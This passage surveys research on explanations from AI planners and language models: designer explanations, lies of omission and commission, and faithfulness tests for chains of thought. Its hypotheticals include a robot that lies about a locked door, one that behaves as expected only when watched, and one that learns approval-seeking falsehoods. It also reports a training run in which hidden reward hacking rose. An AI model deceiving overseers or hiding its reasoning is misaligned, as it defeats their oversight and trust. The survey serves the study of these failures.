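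*Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) extends model reconciliation to cases like this. It defines the designer as whoever made the key choices about the agent and its surroundings. For example, a shopping site's recommendation system appears to suggest products that the user will like, while its designer wants the user to spend more. Caglar and colleagues argue that explaining only the agent's behaviour can mislead people by drawing their attention away from the designer.

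Their main example is a robot that has to reach a flag in as few steps as possible, by a route that a human operator chooses. The designer wants the robot, and so the operator, to pass some adverts. To arrange this, the designer pointed the robot to the left and placed boxes that make another route too narrow for it. An ordinary explanation is that the robot is wide, the gap is narrow, and the route past the adverts is one of the shortest it can take. All of this is true, and the robot is only trying to reach the flag, so an overseer could inspect its whole goal and find no mention of adverts.

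A designer explanation adds the missing part. It assumes that the designer has a goal, $G^D$, and controls certain facts about the starting state, such as where the boxes are. The full explanation has three sets of changes to the overseer's model: $\mathcal{E}_R$ explains the agent's plan, $\mathcal{E}_\mu$ shows that the plan serves the designer, and $\mathcal{E}_\kappa$ describes what the designer could have done differently. They have to meet four conditions:

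1. $\mathcal{E}_R$ and $\mathcal{E}_\mu$ contain only updates that agree with the agent's model, and $\mathcal{E}_\kappa$ changes only facts that the designer controls.
2. The agent's plan is optimal in $M^H + \mathcal{E}_R$.
3. In $M^H + \mathcal{E}_R + \mathcal{E}_\mu$, the agent's plan is still optimal, and every optimal plan achieves $G^D$.
4. In $M^H + \mathcal{E}_R + \mathcal{E}_\mu + \mathcal{E}_\kappa$, at least one optimal plan does not achieve $G^D$.

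The last set is the counterfactual part, which consists of deliberately untrue changes. For example, if the boxes had not been there, the robot could have reached the flag just as easily without passing the adverts. Like an excuse, this set describes a change that would lead to different behaviour, but it is meant to show the designer's influence, not to get the overseer the plan she wanted. This set may not exist, for example if the designer's goal was already true at the start.

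The search looks for the smallest total number of changes. On 20 standard planning problems, it took between 8 and 76 seconds on average, compared with less than half a second for an ordinary minimally complete explanation. The designer part added only one or two changes, all counterfactual.

### What the conditions leave open

The designer may prefer to keep the goal hidden, so Caglar and colleagues expect the explanation to come from an independent system working on the user's behalf. That system has to be given a guess at the designer's goal and a list of what the designer controls, and it then checks whether the guess fits.

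An accidental side effect can meet all four conditions. The planning tests had no designer. The researchers took the robot's optimal plan, picked a random fact that the plan made true along the way and that still held at the end, and called that fact the designer's goal. The search found a designer explanation in every problem. An overseer would therefore need other evidence, such as who benefits, before concluding that anybody intended a side effect.

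The counterfactual can also be wrong about the agent, because the fourth condition tests it only in the overseer's updated model. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot's building controls the door and wants the robot to pass the scanner. Once the overseer hears that the door is locked, the only route in her model is B, which passes the scanner. If the door were open, the best route in her model would be A, which avoids it. The explanation meets all four conditions, so she could hear that the owner locked the door to make the robot pass the scanner. But if she unlocks it, the robot will still take B for the payment. The explanation would be right about the owner's goal but wrong about what makes the robot pass the scanner. An actionable reconciliation explanation avoids this mistake because its excuse has to work in the agent's model as well.

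### People who knew about the adverts chose them more often

Caglar and colleagues tested designer explanations on 120 people, in three groups of 40. One group received no explanations, one received robot explanations, and one received both robot and designer explanations. Everyone saw six scenarios in which a robot recommended a route past adverts, and they could accept it or choose another. Three scenarios had two routes, one with adverts and one without. The other three added a route that the robot couldn't physically take.

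After choosing, participants watched a short video of the robot following the route. Each advert made the video a few seconds longer. The pay was fixed, so participants who avoided adverts earned slightly more per hour, and the researchers counted the advert-free route as the correct choice.

They expected people who knew about the designer's goal to be warier. Trust went the other way:

| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | No explanation | Robot explanation | Robot and designer explanations |
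|---|---|---|---|
| In the robot | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| In the designer | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Participants who received designer explanations trusted the designer significantly more than either of the other groups did. They also trusted the robot significantly more than participants who received no explanation (p = 0.003), but only marginally more than those who received robot explanations alone (p = 0.07).

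The choice of routes changed far more:

| Route chosen | Robot explanation | Robot and designer explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Two routes: avoids the adverts | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Three routes: avoids the adverts | 35.0% | 9.2% |
| Three routes: passes the adverts | 40.8% | 59.9% |
| Three routes: impossible for the robot | 24.2% | 30.9% |

When there were two routes to choose from, people who knew why the adverts were there were about a third as likely to avoid them. Each percentage comes from 40 people making three choices each, so the evidence is weaker than 120 independent choices would provide, but the gap is very large. The last row suggests that some people may not have been reading closely. Both groups had been told why the robot couldn't take the impossible route, and many chose it anyway, though fewer than the 45.8% who did so with no explanation.

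Caglar and colleagues give two reasons for the result, one being that the adverts took too little time for people to mind them. This can't explain the difference between the groups, because the adverts took the same time in each, and people who had heard only robot explanations avoided them in more than half of the two-route scenarios. At most, the short adverts made it easy for people to go along with the designer.

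The other reason is that some participants took the designer's goal as part of their instructions. One wrote that by avoiding the adverts "you might be failing the brief". Another couldn't tell whether the task was to avoid the adverts or to see them. This explains the difference better. The official task was only to get the robot to the flag safely, and nobody had told participants to avoid adverts. When they then read what the designer wanted, they could reasonably take it as a request, since they were being paid to take part. On that reading, they had understood the disclosure and were trying to be helpful.

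It may also help explain the higher trust. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) describes a theory in which trust in a machine depends partly on its purpose, meaning whether people are using it as its designer intended. Someone who learns the designer's intention can see that the robot is doing what it was built to do, whether or not that is good for them. The questionnaire also counted predictability as part of trust, and a designer who always wants people to see adverts is very predictable. But people who received designer explanations also rated their trust in the designer higher when asked about it directly, so predictability wasn't the only thing that changed.

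### Disclosure as a safeguard

Telling an overseer the designer's goal protects her only if she treats that goal as something she can refuse. If the delivery robot's overseer hears that the building's owner wants the robot to pass the scanner, she may object, or she may assume that passing the scanner is now part of the job. Assuming this is worse than not knowing the owner's goal, because without the message she might have kept asking why the robot took the loop. Several participants who had heard only robot explanations were similarly puzzled about why the robot kept choosing the adverts.

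The study doesn't show that a real overseer would defer like this. She would have a task of her own, something to lose if it went badly, and perhaps the authority to change the robot. The participants had only a few seconds at stake and, in effect, worked for the designer, since the researchers played that role. Caglar and colleagues suggest making the adverts more burdensome, paying people for speed and penalising failed routes. Those changes would test whether people put their own interests first when they have more at stake.

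They would not separate deference from misunderstanding unless some participants were also told that the designer's goal is not part of their task. An excuse could then show them what to change, such as which box to move. Neither of Caglar's studies gave people both a designer's goal and a way to undo its effects.

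## How an explanation can lie, omit or persuade

The designer explanations in Caglar and colleagues' study were true, as is every explanation from model reconciliation if the agent's own model, $M^R$, is right. This holds only because the search rejects any update that disagrees with $M^R$. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a planner without this restriction could offer "alternative explanations" that are false according to its own model. It could use its model of the overseer's beliefs to find a falsehood that would satisfy her.

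### The same search without the truth rule

Suppose the corridor door is open and the overseer knows it. She is now wrong only about the scanner payment. The delivery robot takes loop B to collect the payment, and she asks why. The only true explanation is the scanner payment, but the robot could falsely say that the door is locked. If she believed it, B would be optimal in her model too, and she would have no reason to object.

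Each explanation is a single update, so a search that ignored truth would have no basis for selecting the true one. It might even select the lie about the locked door, which can be shorter, depending on how the model is written, and would convince a noisily rational overseer more fully.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), call the unrestricted version a persuasion process. It takes the overseer's model and the plan, and returns any model in which the plan is optimal. Optimality in the returned model is the usual test for a complete explanation, but the process doesn't use the agent's own model, $M^R$, so the plan doesn't have to be optimal there. A robot that had wandered onto the loop because of a software fault could justify itself in the same way.

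Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that finding a lie takes more computation than finding a true explanation. If the two models differ in $k$ features, a truthful search has at most $2^k$ models to consider. An agent that can add or drop any feature of either model has up to $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of features in the two models together. With 20 features in each, that is about a trillion models, compared with two for a truthful search when the only difference is the scanner. But this is the worst case, and the extra computation is a weak safeguard. A search that starts with single updates could try every one-step lie, such as "the door is locked", by testing at most 40 models.

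A lie can also be shorter than any true explanation. In Chakraborti and Kambhampati's example, a supervisor asks a robot for a photo of a swimming pool, and the robot plans a roundabout route because rubble blocks the direct ones. A true explanation has to mention rubble in two places. The robot could instead claim falsely that there is no door between the engine room and the pool, or that rubble blocks that door. Either lie takes only one update. The robot could also report a Wumpus, a monster from a well-known AI puzzle, but it would first have to add monsters to its model.

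In this terminology, an agent tells a lie of omission when it denies something in its own model, and a lie of commission when it makes something up. The first term is confusing because a lie of omission usually means keeping quiet, but here the agent says something false. The distinction also depends on how the model is written. The delivery robot's model contains the fact "the door is open", so claiming that the door is locked removes a fact and is a lie of omission. If the model listed locked doors instead, the same claim would add a false fact and be a lie of commission.

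A denial can be dangerous even when the plan is good. Suppose the Fetch robot's overseer knows that moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so she thinks the robot's plan will fail. The robot could tell her that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, or it could deny that moving requires a lowered torso. Either update makes the plan optimal in her model, but after the denial she might later send the robot off with its torso raised.

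### Four ways to leave a false impression

In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues use "lie" only when an agent communicates information it knows to be false. They acknowledge that the word could also cover reasons constructed after the decision and minimal explanations that rely on the listener's mistakes. An agent can also mislead the overseer without telling her anything, by doing what she expects.

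| | Example | Formal difference | A lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False update | The robot says that the door is locked when it is open | $\mathcal{E}$ disagrees with $M^R$ | Yes |
| True but selective updates | The door is locked and the robot says so, but leaves out the scanner | $\mathcal{E}$ agrees with $M^R$, but $M^H + \mathcal{E}$ still differs from $M^R$ | Disputed |
| Reason constructed afterwards | The door is locked and the robot says so, but it chose the loop without considering the door | $\mathcal{E}$ agrees with $M^R$, but played no part in the choice of $\pi$ | Disputed |
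| Explicable behaviour | The robot takes the corridor and says nothing | $\mathcal{E}$ is empty and $\pi$ is optimal in $M^H$, which still differs from $M^R$ | No, because the robot makes no statement |

Any explanation shorter than a full model patch leaves things out, and most of these omissions are harmless. An explanation is misleading when it works only because the overseer believes something false, such as that corridor C is still closed. A monotonic explanation can't depend on such a mistake, but it can still leave out the scanner, so being monotonic doesn't show that its omissions are harmless.

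The reason for the omission matters too, and the formal definitions don't record it. A robot that picks at random between the door and the scanner may give the same explanation as one with a rule never to mention its reward, but only the second is hiding something. Chakraborti and Kambhampati consider omission for brevity the only form of deception that existing methods produce without anyone programming it. They warn that the listener will base later decisions on a model that is only partly true. They also worry that an agent could question a person to find gaps in their knowledge and then use those gaps to say less, though this is legitimate by the usual standards for explanations.

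An explanation constructed afterwards can pass the test for completeness even if it has nothing to do with how the agent chose its plan. Suppose training has given the delivery robot a habit of heading for scanners, and a separate program explains its routes. If the program reports that the door is locked, its explanation is true and complete, but the locked door played no part in the robot's choice. Sreedharan and colleagues raise this concern about some of their own methods, which explain an agent that doesn't share the user's vocabulary. These methods build a small model from concepts the user knows and use it to explain the behaviour, although the agent never used that model to make decisions.

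Such a reason is still useful to an overseer who only wants to know whether the loop was a good route, but it misleads her if she uses it to predict what the robot will do once someone unlocks the door. An explanation meant to reveal the agent's objective must therefore meet a stricter standard than one meant only to justify the plan.

### Doing what the overseer expects

Explicable behaviour doesn't surprise the overseer, so she has no reason to question it. In the swimming pool example, the supervisor doesn't know about the rubble, so the explicable plan is to climb over it. The robot damages its feet slightly and sends her the photo. But Chakraborti and Kambhampati imagine that its real goal was to enjoy the pool after a day of searching. The best route for that goal is also the one she expects, so she notices nothing. They point out that the definition of explicability allows this because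 it requires only the agent's behaviour, not its reasons, to match her expectations.

An agent may also have to give up some reward to avoid being questioned. When the corridor door is open, a delivery robot that gives enough weight to the overseer's expectations takes corridor A, although it would do better by loop B. If it does this only when she is watching, it will seem well behaved to her and still collect the scanner reward on the trips she doesn't watch. A record of all its routes would reveal the difference, but she would need a reason to check it.

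Sreedharan and colleagues describe planners designed to hide their goals from adversaries. A plan is $k$-ambiguous if everything the observer sees is consistent with at least $k$ goals. For example, a robot fetching one of several medical kits can choose its moves so that coarse location data doesn't show which kit it is fetching. If the goals are independent and the robot randomises its choices in the right way, even an observer who knows the algorithm can identify the true goal with probability at most $1/k$.

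This kind of ambiguity depends on what the observer can't see. Deceptive planning goes further and makes a false goal look more likely than the true one. If the observer sees every move, the deception works only until the robot is so close to its true goal that this goal becomes the most likely explanation. Better monitoring therefore helps when different goals require different behaviour. It would not have helped the supervisor at the pool, where both goals led to the same route.

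### What people said about lying robots

Some researchers have asked whether a robot should ever be allowed to lie. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, put the question to 147 people through an imagined search for survivors after an earthquake. It had three scenarios:

- **Belief shaping.** A rescuer falsely reports that an area is clear, so that a teammate will search somewhere else.
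- **White lies.** A teammate asks about a roundabout route. The rescuer says that a door is blocked, which is quicker than describing all the rubble.
- **Changing the surroundings.** A rescuer without a key blocks a teammate's path, so that the teammate has to open the locked door the rescuer needs.

One group of 49 people imagined doing these things to a human teammate. Another 50 judged a robot that did them to its human teammate, and 48 imagined doing them to a robot. All three groups answered on a five-point scale, then answered again assuming the teammate would probably find out.

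People were split on whether belief shaping was acceptable, and the kind of teammate and the risk of discovery made little difference. More people approved of white lies, with approval at about 60% among those with a robot teammate. Approval fell when the teammate was likely to find out, except among people lying to a robot. Opinions were mixed on changing the surroundings when one person did it to another. More people approved when a robot did it, and about 60% approved when it was done to a robot.

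The study also tested a reason constructed afterwards. Instead of the white lie, the rescuer could say that the two sides of the building don't connect in the upper part of the map. This was true, but the rescuer may not have thought about it while planning the route. Among people with a human teammate, 15% objected and more than half approved. Support was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation to a person, and about 20 points higher when a person gave it to a robot.

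These results are weak evidence that people would let a robot lie to them, because nobody in the study was lied to. Even the 50 people who judged the robot knew the truth and were watching someone else's teammate. The questions also told participants that the lie worked, for example by asking if it was fine "since it achieves greater teaming performance", but a person who is being lied to has no such assurance. Support dropped when the teammate might find out, which suggests that participants expected the teammate to mind.

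### The case for and against white lies

The case for white lies is that they can help a team. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that a robot might tell one when the true explanation would take too long to communicate or understand. In a rescue, the time saved could matter more than an accurate account of the rubble. Kambhampati told ASU News, in *When is it OK for AI to lie?*, that people tell white lies all the time as "part of the societal lubricant". Kim, Tong and colleagues (2021), in *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, use the example of negotiation to argue that the ethics of what a conversational AI system says depend partly on social expectations.

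Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the robot to a doctor, who also knows more than the person relying on them. The Hippocratic Decorum, an ancient text on medical conduct, advises doctors to conceal most things from their patients, because bad news has made many patients worse. The nineteenth-century physician Oliver Wendell Holmes thought patients should hear only as much of the truth as was good for them.

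But support for deception in medicine has fallen among both doctors and patients. One reason is consent, since a patient who doesn't know the truth can't properly agree to a treatment. In Chester v Afshar (2004), a court held a surgeon responsible for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and the patient didn't have to prove that she would have refused the operation. Another reason is what the philosopher Sissela Bok calls "cumulative harm". A placebo works because the patient trusts the doctor, and that trust erodes as people learn that doctors deceive. Trust in explanations could erode in the same way. If the overseer catches the delivery robot lying about the door once, she will have to check the door every time, and even its true explanations will save her no effort.

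The comparison also has limits. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that a doctor's superior position is supposed to be temporary, because treatment aims to restore the patient's independence. An overseer's relationship with a robot has no such end point.

Letting a robot lie also means assuming that it is right about everything else. Sreedharan and colleagues note that it may have a faulty sensor or have overlooked something. If a lie then leads to harm, people may judge the robot far more harshly than for an honest mistake.

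A robot that is allowed to lie for the good of the team uses its own reward function to calculate what is good for the team. The delivery robot calculates that the team benefits if the overseer leaves the scanner payment in place, so it counts a lie about the door as a white lie. Permission to lie is therefore safe only if the objective is already right, and explanations are one of the few ways she can check that.

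White lies may also be less necessary than the rescue scenario suggests. The true statement that the two sides of the building don't connect was as short as the lie about the blocked door. A robot that needs to be quick can often simplify without saying anything false.

### Whether false explanations persuade people

The experiment closest to the overseer's position is in *Mental Model-based Generation of Lies for Insider Threat Modeling* (Cates and Sreedharan, 2026), a paper meant to help organisations defend themselves against trusted members who turn against them. Forty-two people supervised a robot in a simple simulation. They knew it was supposed to take the shortest route, and their job was to stop it if it did anything unexpected. The robot was heading for a different goal. Of the 21 people who got no explanation for its detour, 16 stopped it in time, but only 1 of the 21 who got a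 false explanation did.

The study was small and the task was artificial, but an effect this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The supervisors had noticed the right warning sign, but one false sentence made nearly all of them disregard it.

Other experiments have tested explanations from language models. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI system's answer and a written explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

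| Basis for trust | Share of ratings for wrong answers | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Their own knowledge | 20% | 4.47 | 5.76 |

People who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. Those who relied on their own knowledge could tell them apart, but their average trust rating for wrong answers was still above the middle of the scale. Trust in wrong answers was about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones. The most persuasive explanations resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and references or statistics. Flattery was generally less persuasive.

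Participants chose what to rely on, and probably turned to the explanation when they didn't know the answer, so the table doesn't show that reading an explanation made them less discerning. The average ratings also suggest only mild trust. But overseers, too, ask for explanations when they lack the knowledge to judge for themselves.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, separated the effect of an explanation from that of the answer it supports. Their 589 participants rated how true 20 statements were, then saw an AI system's feedback and could change their ratings. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation. False labels misled people more when they came with an explanation, and deceptive explanations changed people's minds more than honest ones did. People who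 scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably protected. Explanations whose reasons didn't support their conclusion were less convincing, so careful readers have some defence. The delivery robot's overseer wouldn't have this defence, because the robot's reasoning is valid and only its premise, that the door is locked, is false. If the door were locked, B really would be the best route.

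### What a truth rule achieves

Model reconciliation requires every update to be true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule in conversation. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model, a version of GPT-4o in the first three experiments, had instructions to argue either for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

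| Version of the model | People | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing for it | Change in belief after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to be accurate | 818 | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the model was allowed to lie, it was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them. Instructing it to be accurate cut its ability to promote them by roughly two-thirds and had little effect on its ability to refute them. This is good evidence for keeping a rule that the model must be truthful.

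About 91% of the theories were false, yet the model made people believe them slightly more while making mostly accurate claims. Some of the effect may have come from the remaining false claims, but the rest would have to come from which true claims it chose and how it presented them. A truthful explanation can hide a wrong objective in the same way.

People trusted generative AI more after a misleading conversation. In the first experiment, trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory, slightly more than the 0.37-point rise among those who had heard the case against. Participants also rated the misleading arguments as stronger and more informative.

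After the first experiment, the researchers told misled participants what had happened, and a second conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But the correction required someone who knew which claims were false. The overseer can check a claim about a door by going to look at it, but she can't check a claim about a reward function that way because she can't inspect it.

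A correct explanation from another source may not fully offset a wrong one. *Beyond Detection* (2025) tested an AI fact-checking system alongside articles from Snopes, a fact-checking website. When the system was wrong, its explanations distorted people's beliefs and partly cancelled out the benefit of a correct Snopes article shown next to them.

Newer models may refuse to mislead people in this way. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. But this kind of refusal depends on the model recognising the request as harmful, and "explain why you took the loop" doesn't look harmful.

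### Deception that nobody intended

In most of these experiments, someone had deliberately arranged for the explanation to mislead. Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that deception in model reconciliation also has to be programmed, apart from the omissions that come with brevity. This holds for a planner, whose explanations are true unless someone removes the rule that they must be, but not for systems that learn what to say. Kim and colleagues quote a 2017 paper on negotiating agents that learned to deceive "without any explicit human design" because deception helped them reach their goals.

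Training that rewards approval can have the same result. Suppose the delivery robot learns its explanations from ratings, and the overseer gives a high rating whenever an explanation settles her question. When the door is open, she complains if the robot says "I get a reward for passing the scanner", but "the door is locked" satisfies her if she doesn't check. Training will therefore make the second answer more common. This can happen even if the robot has no model of her beliefs and doesn't represent the answer as false. Danry and colleagues similarly distinguish deliberate misuse from sycophancy, in which human feedback teaches a language model to match people's beliefs instead of being truthful.

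Whether this counts as lying depends on the definition. Cates and Sreedharan use a traditional one, in which a liar believes the statement is false and intends someone else to believe it. They conclude that a chatbot isn't lying if it has neither a conflicting picture of reality nor an aim that the false belief would serve. *Truthful AI* (2021) instead defines a lie as a false statement that was selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. By that definition, the trained robot is lying about the door, whether or not it has anything like an intention.

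Both cases mislead the overseer equally, but they need different repairs. If a planner has searched for a convenient falsehood, its programmers can restore the truth rule and check each update against $M^R$. A robot trained on approval may have no such rule, so its programmers have to change what the training rewards, for instance by having raters check the door before they score the answer. The robot would then stop earning high ratings for the lie, but when the door really was locked, it would still earn high ratings for mentioning the door and leaving out the scanner.

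## Checking explanations from learned agents and language models

Programmers can check a planner's explanation against $M^R$, but a neural network trained by trial and error has no readable list of preconditions, costs and goals. Its behaviour depends on a huge number of learned weights, none of them labelled "scanner payment". The developers may still have the reward function they used in training, but the network can learn habits that the reward function doesn't specify.

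Any explanation of a learned agent's behaviour is a hypothesis. An overseer can't look up in the network whether "the robot took the loop because the door was locked" is true, but she can work out what the robot would do if it were true and check whether the robot does that.

### Fitting a readable model to an unreadable agent

Planning researchers first tried to build a small, readable model of the agent's task and use it to explain the agent's behaviour. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, did this for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about climbing around a dungeon, and for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The user sees the agent's plan and proposes an alternative. The system must then show that the alternative fails or is less efficient, using only concepts the user understands.

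Each concept, such as "skull on the left", has a classifier, a small program trained to detect whether the concept applies at a given moment in the game. Suppose the user asks why the agent jumped over a skull instead of walking left. In the simulator, walking left fails. The system lists every concept absent at that moment, including "no skull on the left", since any of them could be a missing precondition. It then samples similar moments to find ones where walking left works, and crosses off any concept absent at one of them, because walking left doesn't require it. If it crosses off every concept, it reports that the user's vocabulary is too small to explain the failure.

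When the alternative works but costs more than the agent's plan, the system looks for a few concepts that set a minimum cost for the alternative's steps. For example, attacking when there is a skull on the left costs at least 500, whereas the agent's whole plan costs 20.

A concept can survive this process by luck, so the system also estimates the probability that it really is a precondition. In the simplest case, the classifiers never make mistakes and the samples are independent. If an irrelevant concept would be present in a share $b$ of samples, and a concept has been present in all $n$ samples where the action worked, its initial probability $p$ rises to

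$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,b^n}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and ten samples, confidence reaches 0.999 for a concept that is present half the time, but only 0.74 for one present 90% of the time. The published method also allows for classifier errors. It identified the right concept in every test, though it gave one very common concept a confidence of only 0.511.

In 19 of 20 responses, people preferred being told the missing precondition to being told only which action had failed. In another study, students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. The 23 who were told about missing preconditions took 44 seconds on average to finish, and the 25 who saw saliency maps took 134.

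However, that study measured how well people understood the game, which is weak evidence of whether they would notice a wrong objective. The confidence estimate has the same limit, because it concerns whether the game requires something, and a network could choose the right move without having learned that requirement. The method also explains only the user's alternative. If the corridor door were open and the delivery robot took the loop for the scanner payment, the system could show that corridor A has a cost of 4 and the robot's plan a cost of 2, without explaining why the loop's cost is so low.

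Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from a user's own concepts can easily reinforce the user's confirmation bias. For example, an overseer who suspects a problem with doors will supply concepts about doors. Sreedharan and colleagues describe their method as a special case of model reconciliation in which the overseer's model is empty, so the method does not identify which false belief made the plan surprising.

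### Rules that copy the agent's behaviour

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, instead learn readable logical rules that approximate a trained agent's behaviour, again in terms that a user has defined. Their "activation rate" measures how well the rules for each action match what the agent does. They also measure the distance between two sets of rules, which can reveal a change in an agent's strategy during training even if its total reward has stayed the same. An overseer could use this to find when a rule about scanners first appeared.

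*ReShap* (2026) scores a readable copy by its fidelity, the share of states $S$ in which the copy and the original choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{copy}}(s) = \pi_{\text{original}}(s)\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for each match and 0 for each mismatch.

A high score can hide what an overseer needs to know. Suppose the corridor door was locked on 95 of the delivery robot's last 100 trips, and the robot took the loop on all 100. The rule "take the loop if the door is locked, and otherwise the corridor" matches 95% of the trips. Only the other five, when the robot took the loop even though the door was unlocked, suggest that it has another reason for taking the loop, so the overseer would learn more from reading those mismatches than from the score.

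She also has to know what to look for. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) addresses the problem that non-experts often don't know which questions to ask about an AI system's limits. Its method identifies what an agent can do and describes it in the user's terms, regardless of how the agent represents things internally.

*The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) takes account of what the overseer already believes, which rules and lists of capabilities do not. It gives the agent a model of the overseer that has the same structure as the agent's own model but different probabilities. The agent then chooses the message that brings the two models closest together. For a trained network, the message is a mask that hides part of the scene, and a good mask leaves enough visible for the agent to choose the same action. This is close to model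 reconciliation for a learned agent, but Persiani and Hellström report only preliminary, qualitative results for these explanations. The method also assumes that a person's model of a network has the same structure as the network's own model, which seems unlikely outside simple tasks.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

Language models seem to avoid the vocabulary problem because they can give their reasons in ordinary English. They may write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought, or explain the answer afterwards. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) represents an explanation given afterwards with two equations:

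$$Y = f(X, U_Y), \qquad Z = g(X, Y, U_Z).$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ the decision and $Z$ the explanation. $U_Y$ and $U_Z$ stand for everything else that affects the decision and the explanation respectively, such as the model's tendencies and random variation. The explanation depends on the prompt and the decision, but it need not depend on how the model reached that decision.

The paper's test changes one detail of the prompt and checks whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the detail. In its example, a model judges whether Jordan is being generous to a colleague or taking credit. Adding the word "secretly" changes the answer from generosity to taking credit. A faithful explanation would mention the secrecy. If the model gives the new answer but repeats its old justification about a generous colleague, the explanation no longer accounts for the decision.

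Many measurements of chains of thought use the same idea, with a hint about the answer as the extra detail. If a hint changes a model's answer, the reasoning ought to mention it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) collects several results:

- Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases.
- Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. How developers had trained a model predicted its score better than its size did.
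- Another 2026 experiment found that training models only on whether their answers are correct reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points, without reducing accuracy.

These figures are hard to compare because they come from different models and tests. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) points to a further difficulty. A model that mentions one kind of cue may not mention another, so an overseer can't treat a published percentage as the chance that a particular explanation is complete.

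*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than other language models. They often reveal an intention to cheat when cheating takes several steps of reasoning, but frequently leave it out when the shortcut is simple. Choosing the route with a scanner on it is a very simple shortcut, so a model might not mention that intention.

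A model might leave a hint out of its explanation just to be brief, but an overseer looking for a wrong objective still needs to know that the hint influenced the model.

Incomplete explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A second language model sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question, and predicts the first model's answer to the new question. It does this with and without the explanation. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain:

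$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with explanation}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without explanation}}.$$

The paper concludes that models' explanations of their own behaviour help predict it. This is compatible with the low figures for hints, because an explanation can mention enough real reasons to improve a prediction and still omit the hint that a researcher planted.

An overseer who reads only the answer has even less information. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies how open-weight models' written reasoning can diverge from their answers, so a reason that appears in the reasoning may be missing from the answer.

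### Changing the reasoning to see whether it matters

Researchers can also edit a model's reasoning without changing the question. *RFEval* (2026) inserts reasoning that argues for a different conclusion, to see whether it affects the answer. If it doesn't, the original reasoning may not have affected the answer either. *RFEval* also requires the reasoning and answer to agree, since a model that argues for one conclusion and gives another has not explained its answer.

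*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a version in which the model edits its own explanation, changing as little as possible to make it support a different answer. The model then answers the question again, given the edited explanation. If the answer changes, the original explanation counts as faithful. This test seems too easy to pass, because a model that always gives the answer supported by the explanation in its prompt will pass every time, even if its original explanation had nothing to do with its original answer.

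Reasoning can also affect the answer at some steps and not at others. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which corrupting individual steps in chains of thought stopped affecting the answer about 70–85% of the way through. An overseer who reads only the last few lines may therefore be reading the steps that least affect the answer.

Another option is to ask the model what change to its input would have changed its decision, then make that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) does this with ten open-weight models, on tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. If the decision stays the same after the change, the model's explanation was wrong. The overseer doesn't have to guess which detail matters, but the model gets to choose which detail is tested. A delivery robot with a scanner reward of 2 could truthfully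 name the locked door and never mention the scanner.

### When training acts on the reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put pressure directly on this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The results concern reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

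| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

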